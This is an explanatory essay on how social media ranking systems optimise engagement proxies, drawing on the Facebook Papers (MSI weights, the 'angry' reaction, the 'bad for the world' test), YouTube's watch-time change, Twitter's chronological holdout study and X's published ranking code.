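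Real operators record much more than session length, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that other signals may help. But to use them, operators must make assumptions about how each signal relates to what people want, which behaviour alone cannot confirm. Lerman adds that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent between people than considered judgements. This makes them easier to predict, so a model trained on behaviour will tend to favour them. Lerman proposes this as a framework for research and does not estimate the size of the effect.

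The model assumes that the reflective self should always prevail, which is also open to question. People may say they want more documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them. The model's point about data is more secure, because it requires only that the two selves want different things and that the operator cannot tell which one is acting.

### What it costs users to correct a feed

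Users can try to teach the system what they want by ignoring posts that they would later regret opening. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when this is worth the effort. In the model, the system tries to maximise engagement by offering either a tempting item or a more rewarding one. Once the user opens an item, impulse determines how long she stays, so she can object only by not opening it.

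Say the tempting item is worth 8 to her and the rewarding one 10. If she always accepts the tempting item, she gets 8 each time. If she declines it once and the system learns from this, she gets nothing now and 10 each time afterwards. Shirali shows that declining pays only if the number of interactions over which she plans is greater than:

10 / (10 − 8) = 5

If the tempting item were worth 9, she would have to plan over more than 10 interactions, because she would give up more now for a smaller gain later. A user who does not plan that far ahead accepts the tempting items, and the system keeps recommending them. The threshold applies when other users' behaviour pulls the system strongly towards tempting items. If enough people share her interests, she can steer the system without this much foresight, so those who need it tend to be people with less common tastes.

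A button that signals disinterest would help a user steer the system. Suppose that pressing it takes 1 unit of effort and that tempting items hold her attention twice as long as rewarding ones. The number of interactions she must plan ahead then falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can show her preference without refusing every tempting item. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system fully understands their strategies, so an actual button may help less.

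### When a proxy is good enough

How well a proxy tracks the goal when it is maximised depends partly on the size of its rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that Goodhart's law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a few enormous errors largely determine which items score highest. Among those items, a higher score then tends to go with a lower true value.

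The probability of a reply cannot exceed 1, which limits how large an error in predicting it can be. Total reshares and viewing time have no such limit, so an operator probably takes a greater risk by rewarding a post's total reach than by ranking it on one user's chance of replying.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose the starting feed in the table is the best one available to the reader, p never exceeds 0.1, and the value of an item stays within 0.1 of 3. Their theorem then implies that she would lose at most 0.74 of her 4 units if the operator maximised session length.

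An operator needs evidence from outside the engagement data to find out whether its content meets these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Surveys produce far less data than engagement does, but the operator may need only enough to judge how far it can trust the engagement data.

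### Does retention escape the problem?

Companies increasingly try to improve *retention*, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this as a way to improve long-term satisfaction, and notes that a larger and more loyal user base is worth more to the company. A feed that people enjoy for a week and then abandon should at least score poorly on retention.

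The two-self model gives some support to this view, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A second reader might have better things to do, so that her time is worth 1.5 units per item instead of the first reader's 1. As moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.75, her net benefit becomes negative and she stops opening the app, while the first reader's sessions grow from three items to five. An operator that counted returning users would notice the loss, but one that looked only at the sessions of those who stayed would see an improvement.

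Retention still misses a lot about how much readers benefit. The first reader keeps coming back as her benefit falls from 4 units to 1, and she stops only when it drops below zero. Outside the model, people may return from habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out. Someone whose friends all use one app may keep opening its feed even though she dislikes it.

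Retention is also difficult to optimise directly. In *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) describe the signal as sparse, delayed and uncertainly related to how users respond to individual items. Their method treats a user's return as an estimate of her satisfaction at the end of a session, then divides the credit among the items she saw. Each item's share is a new proxy, and it can be wrong even if retention is a good measure.

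*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that one such method, based on revisiting behaviour, improved long-term retention in an online experiment with 24 million users, and that Pinterest uses it for its Related Pins recommendations. This is good evidence that an operator can raise retention through a more immediate signal, but it doesn't show whether those users were better off.

Even a perfect measure of users' satisfaction would leave out everyone else. The subject of a false rumour may never have opened the app, so her interests have no effect on its retention figures. If the rumour keeps others coming back, her reputation corresponds to an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and nothing in the retention objective protects it.

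## What happened when Facebook and YouTube changed what their systems maximise?

Operators can replace a proxy when they see it drifting from their aim, as YouTube did in 2012 and Facebook did in 2018. Outsiders know far more about Facebook's change because a former employee shared more than a thousand internal documents.

### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely a user was to click on them. Narayanan writes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this made clickbait thumbnails ubiquitous, so YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. A video the user ignores counts as zero minutes, and one she abandons after a minute counts as one minute.

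Suppose 10% of users would click on a video with a shocking thumbnail and watch for 30 seconds on average, while 4% would click on a plainly labelled one and watch for five minutes. The first video ranks higher if the system maximises clicks, but not if it maximises expected watch time. The system calculates expected watch time by multiplying the chance of a click by the time watched afterwards, which gives 3 seconds for the first video and 12 for the second.

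Watch time is probably harder for creators to fake than clicks, since a thumbnail alone won't hold a viewer. But creators can still pad a video, and which videos the system favours also depends on how the operator defines watching. In a 2016 passage that Narayanan quotes, YouTube's researchers describe training a model to treat a completed video as a success. Such a model would tend to favour a 20-second clip, which most people can finish, over a 40-minute lecture, even though someone who gives up halfway through the lecture has watched for 20 minutes. A model that predicts minutes watched would favour the lecture.

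By 2016, YouTube was collecting viewers' opinions through surveys inside the product and thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Its researchers trained on watches instead because they had orders of magnitude more data on them. An operator can get round a shortage of survey answers by training a second model on the existing ones to predict what people would answer about other content. Facebook later did this in its "bad for the world" test.

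YouTube was clearly able to choose a new objective, and it corrected a fault it had noticed in the old one. There is much less evidence on whether it could predict the new objective's effects. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies examined the effects of their own algorithms. Without measurements from before and after the switch, outsiders can't tell how much misleading thumbnails declined or whether viewers were more satisfied with what they watched.

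### The leaked Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, shared the documents that became known as the Facebook Files or Facebook Papers. Members of Congress and journalists obtained them in autumn 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that Gizmodo then worked with outside academics and an American Civil Liberties Union technologist to redact the documents and publish them in batches.

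The Facebook Papers include research reports, proposals, launch notes and conversations between employees. Some are quite informal. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote a May 2018 presentation in which an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". The papers are good evidence of what staff measured and proposed, but weaker evidence of why executives made particular decisions, since much of that comes from employees' accounts of meetings. Narayanan notes that few of the documents date from after the first half of 2020, so later changes to the weights may be missing.

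### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that News Feed would help people interact more with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that he presented the change as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

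Facebook also had a business reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why". They suspected that videos and other professional content were part of the problem, so more interaction between friends seemed good for both users and the company.

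The new target was a measure called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that the system would predict which posts users might want to interact with their friends about and rank those posts higher. He also warned publishers and businesses that their posts would get less space (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2018).

Staff had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. These were the values for the first half of 2018:

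| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 in Metz's account, 5 or 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

An interaction counted as significant only if it contained at least five different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. A reshare therefore earned the 30 points Narayanan gives only if the user added something to it. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

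Facebook used MSI as both a launch metric and a scoring formula. It measured its success by the points that interactions actually earned, and its ranking system ordered posts by the points it predicted they would earn. A flaw in the points would therefore affect both the feed and the test of whether the feed had improved.

Facebook set the points partly by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write. The points therefore also reflected what would make people post more.

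Many of the people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the person sharing and that person's friends. A reshare still counted for 5 points, or 30 with enough added text. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the survey apparently did not ask about the content of posts or comments. A length requirement filters out short comments such as "nice!" but lets long insults through.

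In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had been significant and exchanged between strangers, they would have earned 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points, the same as 144,000 likes with no reduction for distance.

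### What the 2018 change did

The best-known figure for the fall in time spent predates the January change. In its fourth-quarter 2017 results, Facebook (2018) reported that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. WGBH (2018) puts this at about 5% of total time, while the number of daily users rose slightly to 1.4 billion. That is about two minutes a day for each daily user.

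The evidence on what followed is mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. In tests in August 2018, the new system slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, revenue and the time people spent looking at News Feed both increased. These accounts may be compatible, since people could have spent more time on News Feed and less on other parts of Facebook, such as videos.

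The results also differed between countries. By April 2018, Facebook had found that maximising MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that maximising MSI no longer increased *sessions*, the number of times people opened Facebook, so the measure had apparently stopped serving even part of its business purpose.

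As for the stated aim, an internal memo reported that people found content from close connections more meaningful and that this content was more trustworthy. But many users told Facebook in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had fallen.

Peretti's complaint deserves some caution because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. But a memo that November gave his complaint some independent support. It found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and grim news might attract both clicks and unhappy comments, but it does show that publishers had something to gain from upsetting people.

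Facebook researchers heard similar complaints from political parties on a research trip to the European Union, according to an internal report dated April 2019 and cited by Stars and Stripes (2021). Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. The researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India.

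Political parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, and the change had no comparison group. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise over 15 months in the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made debate more hostile under any ranking system. The parties' accounts are more persuasive about the incentive they faced, because people in several countries independently described the same incentive and admitted to acting on it.

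An outside study found that engagement with local Republican parties' pages had risen markedly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018, but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. This makes a general surge of interest in those parties a less likely explanation. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, cautioned that they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

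Facebook could choose a new target and predict some effects on quantities it already measured. For example, it expected time spent and publishers' reach to fall. It was much worse at predicting how publishers and political parties would adapt. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

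### Removing the downstream prediction

When choosing what to show a user, one part of the system, called *downstream MSI*, favoured posts that people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share again.

Suppose a neighbour's post scores 6 points and a rumour scores 5 based on the user's own predicted reactions. The downstream prediction of how much other people will spread each post then adds 1 point to the neighbour's post and 4 to the rumour. The user therefore sees the rumour first, because it now leads by 9 points to 7.

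In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled beyond the original author's friends and followers. Staff later concentrated on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. ("Civic" here roughly means political and social.)

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, she reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By this account, Facebook would fix the problem only as far as it could without materially lowering MSI, the measure that had caused it.

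Limiting the change to certain subjects also had a technical drawback. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, explains that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in those countries, and any post it missed would keep its downstream points. Staff therefore planned to remove the downstream prediction from all posts for a small group of users, alongside tests of two other limits on resharing. The experiment would run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States, and measure inflammatory content and misinformation as well as MSI and sessions.

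One employee asked whether the evidence linking long chains of reshares to harmful posts came only from the United States. A colleague replied that Facebook had already demoted such reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen less inflammatory content. The exchange shows that Facebook could correct its system in individual countries, although staff were still asking whether findings from one country held in another.

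When Facebook cut the weight on reshares in 2020, it kept a high weight on comments. Narayanan suspects that this encouraged divisive posts in a new way, because provocative posts reliably draw comments. He acknowledges that nobody can confirm this without more internal documents.

In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. It later reduced the visibility of news and politics much more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Reactions to news increased again after the company, now called Meta, reversed the policy in 2025. Reactions only indirectly measure what people saw, but the contrast with non-news pages suggests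 that Meta could lower and then raise the visibility of a whole category of content.

Meta could also undo its earlier corrections. In January 2025 it told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to sources and an internal document cited in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

### The "angry" reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the "like" button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, each counted five times as much as a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook chose this weight because selecting an emoji takes an extra step and suggests a stronger response. Facebook also tended to give new features high weights to encourage people to use them. Live video could be weighted up to 600 times as heavily as other posts, which helped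 some poor-quality videos spread extremely fast.

The weight on "angry" changed four times, if its introduction is included:

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" at 2 |

For the last change, Metz gives a planned date of around 1 October, from a staff post of 15 September.

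The "angry" reaction was an ambiguous signal from the start. A user who clicks it under a report about a polluted river may be grateful for the report, or may be angry with whoever posted it and want to see less from them. Zuckerberg once suggested using the reaction to show dislike, although the system would respond by showing more similar content.

A Facebook employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

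Facebook first tried demoting posts that drew disproportionate anger. In April 2019 it introduced a way to lower their scores, although the leaked documents do not make clear how or where it used this. The same year, a data scientist discovered that demotions could fail on posts with very high scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Facebook typically demoted a bad post by halving its score, and a post with a billion points would have to be halved about 21 times to fall below 500.

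Staff also proposed cutting the weights of the reactions that appeared most often on harmful posts. By late 2019 the plan kept "love" and "sad" at a weight of 4, but managers dropped the proposal at the last minute. A staff member later explained that the cautious side had preferred not to value some emotions above others. Cultural differences complicated the choice further. An employee noted that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. A proposal to remove the "angry" button altogether also failed.

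Research in 2020 found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5. In July, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be easier to defend in public, then settled on 0.

After Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these effects were. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes, so it is somewhat unclear how much the "angry" change contributed by itself.

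The lack of a downside is less surprising given how seldom people used the angry reaction. Facebook counted 429 million angry clicks a week in 2020, compared with 63 billion likes. At a weight of 4, those clicks would earn about 1.7 billion points, less than 3% of the points from likes. The weight could greatly affect the few posts that made people furious but have little effect on the average feed.

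This correction was about as simple as any an operator can make, and it seems to have worked. Facebook took three years to make it in full, even though an employee had described the likely problem near the start and data scientists had confirmed it by 2019. The company could have changed the weight at any time, so the delay came from deciding whether to do so.

### The "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook tried to measure something closer to a public aim by asking users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people.

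A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted them. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe the results of two versions:

| Version | Objectionable posts in the feed | Use of Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demotion | Fewer | Sessions fell |
| Weaker demotion of a larger set of posts | More than with the strong version | No fall in sessions or time spent |

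The team's summary called the first results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". Facebook launched the second version.

People may have opened the app less because they found the new feed dull, or because it no longer provoked them into coming back to check on an argument. They may also have enjoyed posts that they considered harmful to other people. In that case the survey and the session count were both accurate, and Facebook had to choose between what users wanted to read and what those users thought was good for society.

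The survey was also an imperfect measure of the public good. Users can't easily judge whether an unfamiliar medical claim is false, and a majority may call an unpopular protest bad for the world. Narayanan notes that Facebook had no theory of what is good for the world and left even that judgement to its users.

Facebook could predict the effects of its changes much better here than in 2018. It tested both versions before deciding and could see how each affected the quantities it cared about. It could also correct the feed in the intended direction, but it limited how much use of the product it would give up to do so. The reports do not give the size of the fall in sessions. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that Facebook had never changed News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That can be true even if a fall in sessions is enough to block a change that staff otherwise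 favour.

### Facebook's replies

Facebook disputed journalists' interpretation of the documents more than the figures in them. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. But Facebook's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the new system rewarded divisive posts. That could be true even if most political division has other causes.

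A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the earlier system had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said that Facebook had done significant research on it and had tested the new scale three times, at various strengths, on some users before the launch. Those tests would have shown how users responded during the trial period, but they could hardly have shown how a Polish party would write its posts a year later. Parties had no reason to adapt to a change that reached only a fraction of their audience.

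Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce the damage. The leaked papers support his claim about the team, which produced much of the evidence against MSI. They also show that executives several times rejected or delayed its proposals.

Some of the criticism of the press coverage was fair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's headline singled out anger, when Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight. Facebook had not set out to reward anger in particular. But its public account of the weights was misleading because it understated them. In 2017 the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when each one counted five times as much.

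## Can a company see what its own ranking system is doing?

An operator knows far more about its ranking system than any outsider, but it learns only about what it measures. It can watch charts of user activity, compare versions of the feed in A/B tests, or keep a group of users on an old version for years. Facebook tested its 2018 scoring change three times before launch, yet it was still collecting complaints from European political parties more than a year later.

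### Dashboards

A dashboard is a page of charts that staff check regularly. The charts might track sessions, comments, reports, and views of posts that fact-checkers have rated false. They are good for spotting sudden changes but poor for explaining them, because many possible causes occur at once. In a week when views of false posts rise, the company may have launched several feed changes and a government may have called an election.

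Averages can also hide a serious problem. Suppose one user in a hundred starts seeing ten times as many posts about extreme dieting, while nothing changes for anyone else. The average rises by only 9%, and a popular television programme could cause a rise of that size.

Many charts also depend on software that classifies posts. Facebook's classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence, so a chart based on it would have missed the same posts. If nobody has defined a harm, such as lost sleep, there is no chart for it.

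### What A/B tests leave out

A/B tests are better at identifying causes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and outside events such as an election affect both, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change being tested. This holds only if the version one person gets does not affect other people, but on a social network it usually does.

Suppose each user has 100 friends, each of whom reshares one rumour a month, and a new version of the feed makes people reshare two. If the company tests the new version on 1% of users, an average user in either group has one friend who reshares two rumours and 99 who reshare one, so both groups receive 101 rumours. The test shows that the new version doubles resharing, but it shows no difference in the number of rumours people receive, even though that number will rise to 200 once everyone has the new version.

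Operators can reduce this problem by giving whole communities or countries the same version, so that most of a user's friends have it too. But they then have far fewer groups to compare, and a local scandal can easily outweigh the effect they are looking for.

Tests also miss how authors will adapt. Suppose a columnist's angrier posts reach 10,000 readers, and a new version triples their reach among the 1% of readers who have it. Their total audience rises to 10,200, which she would never notice amid normal variation. After launch it rises to 30,000, and she has a reason to write more angry posts. Other columnists do the same, and the operator is now ranking a different supply of posts from the one in its test.

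Operators often run tests for only days or weeks, which is too short to reveal harms that build up over a year. Small losses also accumulate. If each change makes users 0.1% less satisfied, a test will probably not detect the loss, and the team can honestly report that it found no harm. After 200 such changes, satisfaction will have fallen by about 18%.

### Twitter's chronological holdout

A *holdout group* is a set of randomly chosen users who do not receive a change, or a series of changes, for a long time. The operator can compare them with everyone else to measure effects that individual tests are too short or too small to detect.

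Twitter had an unusually good control group for studying its ranking system. When it introduced machine learning to its home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on a feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts by the time *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used it to study political content. The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared the group with a sample of 4% of the remaining accounts. Accounts in the sample had the ranked feed, although users could switch ranking off.

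The first part of the study covered posts by national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, from 3,634 accounts, between 1 April and 15 August 2020. A user counted as having encountered a post if at least half of it stayed on her screen for half a second. The researchers then calculated *amplification*:

Amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

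If 3% of users with the ranked feed saw at least one of a party's posts on a given day, compared with 1% of those with the chronological feed, the party's amplification was 200%.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party in the study, in some cases by more than 200%. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

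These results did not carry over to individual politicians. Some gained as much as 400% in reach and others lost reach, but there was no statistically significant link between party and amplification. Huszár and colleagues explain that both findings can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians who reach 10 people apiece on the chronological feed, with no overlap within either party. If ranking doubles each politician's audience to 20, but Party A's politicians now reach the same 20 people while Party B's still reach different people, Party A's combined audience stays at 20 and Party B's grows from 20 to 40.

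| | Party's audience, chronological | Party's audience, ranked | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Party B | 20 | 40 | 100% |

All four politicians have an amplification of 100%, but only Party B gains as a party. Whether the feed treats the two parties equally depends on whether one thinks individual or party amplification matters, and more data would not settle that choice.

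Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country, so the study did not support the common belief that ranking favours the political extremes. Results for American news depended on who rated the outlets. Using AllSides ratings, the study found that ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. Under Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left gained noticeably less than most other categories.

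People in the holdout, who had the chronological feed, still saw posts that others had shared after finding them on a ranked feed, which probably made the two groups more alike. Huszár and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the true effect. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve the ranked feed, so the system changed throughout the experiment, partly in response to its results.

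The comparison also combined two changes, because the ranked feed both reordered posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow. To find out which change helped the Conservatives, an operator would need a third group that saw reordered posts without the added ones.

### What Twitter could not explain

Twitter said in its statement on the study that it had identified what was happening, but that explaining why was "a significantly more difficult question to answer". It said it needed to analyse the root causes before deciding what, if anything, to change. Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might account for the gap, but had not tested this.

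Twitter also proposed a standard under which amplification would be a problem if it came from how the company had built the algorithm rather than from how people interacted with it. This distinction is hard to apply to a system that learns from interactions. If supporters of one party reply more often, and the model learns to predict more replies to that party's posts, the resulting amplification comes both from users' behaviour and from Twitter's choice to rank posts higher when it expects replies.

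Twitter could still have tested possible causes one at a time. It could have lowered the weight on replies for a random group of users, or trained a model without information about who follows whom, and then measured amplification again. If either change had shrunk the gap between parties, Twitter would have found one factor that affected it, even without understanding the model's parameters.

That kind of work needs staff who are allowed to do it. The study came from a team that Twitter had set up to examine the ethics, transparency and accountability of its machine learning. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, noted that the company had since fired its algorithmic transparency team under Musk. Losing such staff can leave a company unable to investigate a pattern like the one Twitter found with its holdout, even if its code stays the same.

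### Facebook's failed demotions

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in News Feed. The system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had found to be repeatedly sharing misinformation. Instead it was spreading those posts, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

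The engineers could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During that period, the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. An intermittent fault like this is hard to trace because engineers can't study it while the system is behaving normally. An A/B test might not have helped either, because if the faulty code ran for both groups, both would have had the same surge.

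A more direct check would be to sample posts that the system should demote and confirm every hour that their final scores have fallen. This could reveal a broken rule before view counts changed, but it would miss posts that the classifiers had failed to recognise.

The internal report estimated that the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This does not mean half of what people saw was harmful. Meta spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company had detected five episodes, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He also said that very few posts were eligible for demotion, but *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) pointed out that he gave no data.

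Both accounts could be accurate. If posts from repeat offenders made up 1 view in 200, a 30% rise would take them to 1.3 views in 200. This would hardly affect an average, but it would add a great many views on a service with more than a billion daily users. Nobody outside Meta can calculate the real number from what the company disclosed.

Facebook's engineers traced the failure to a software bug and fixed it, so Carpenter's description of Facebook as "an uncontrollable beast" goes further than the evidence. The engineers' dashboards had alerted them to the problem, but they took about five months to find the cause. The delay came from the ordinary difficulty of maintaining a huge piece of software and had little to do with anything the ranking models had learned.

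Other operators have similar faults. In October 2025, X confirmed a "significant bug" that had made posts from accounts people follow appear less often. X said it had fixed the bug, but some users continued to report problems (Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days*). Users can notice when their friends disappear from the feed, but they cannot tell when a post they see should have been demoted.

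### What published code adds

An operator can share its code so that others can look for problems. When X expanded its published code in August 2026, it said it wanted people to find out for themselves whether the company limited their reach, whether the system was fair and why they saw particular posts, Social Media Today reported.

X's earlier releases that year were of limited use for this. The January release left out the training data, the trained model and, "for security reasons", the weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said that nobody could really use it for an audit. According to Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (2026), the May code did not compile. It referred to more than 60 settings, such as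 the weights for likes and reports, but the code that defined them was missing.

The August release was much more useful. X published the weights of its scoring model, Phoenix, and the code it uses to train and run the model. It also supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations so that people could run experiments without X's computers (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). X gave outside researchers early access before the release, and says they trained and ran the scoring system independently (ETV Bharat, *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*, 2026).

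X did not publish the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Kumari reports that X argued people could use them to evade the rules or create spam. That worry is reasonable, but without the systems, outsiders can't test which posts Grok would flag, even though they can read the rule that hides a labelled post from strangers.

A pilot tool called Under the Hood lets some users download a record of the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts in the past month. A user might learn that X had labelled her posts as spam. To tell whether the system was fair, she would also need to know how it had labelled similar posts by other people.

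Reading the code is a good way to answer some specific questions. After the August release, people worried that a group could bury a post by reporting it together. According to code comments that Antipov describes, a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it should therefore have much less effect.

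Reading the code can reveal a rule that favours paying subscribers, but it cannot show that the system is unbiased, because the trained model may favour one party even if no rule does. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, made this argument about the January code in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. He thinks Musk no longer needs to have programmers write a political preference into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This was an expert opinion, and Wiedemann had not measured what the model favours.

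Readers also need to know whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised that third parties would check the live system against the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). They would have to repeat the check whenever X changed its weights.

### Why code does not predict a feed

Someone who runs Phoenix on synthetic data can confirm that the program works but can't learn what the live feed favours, because that depends on what real users have done.

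Suppose an angry post and a joke get equal numbers of likes, and replies carry X's August weight of 5. If 4% of users in the training records reply to posts like the angry one and 1% reply to posts like the joke, the trained model gives the angry post 0.20 points for replies and the joke 0.05. If the percentages are reversed, the same code and weights give the joke 0.20 points and rank it first.

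In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan writes that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The training data would therefore help outsiders most, but operators also have the best reason to withhold it, because it records what individual people read and did.

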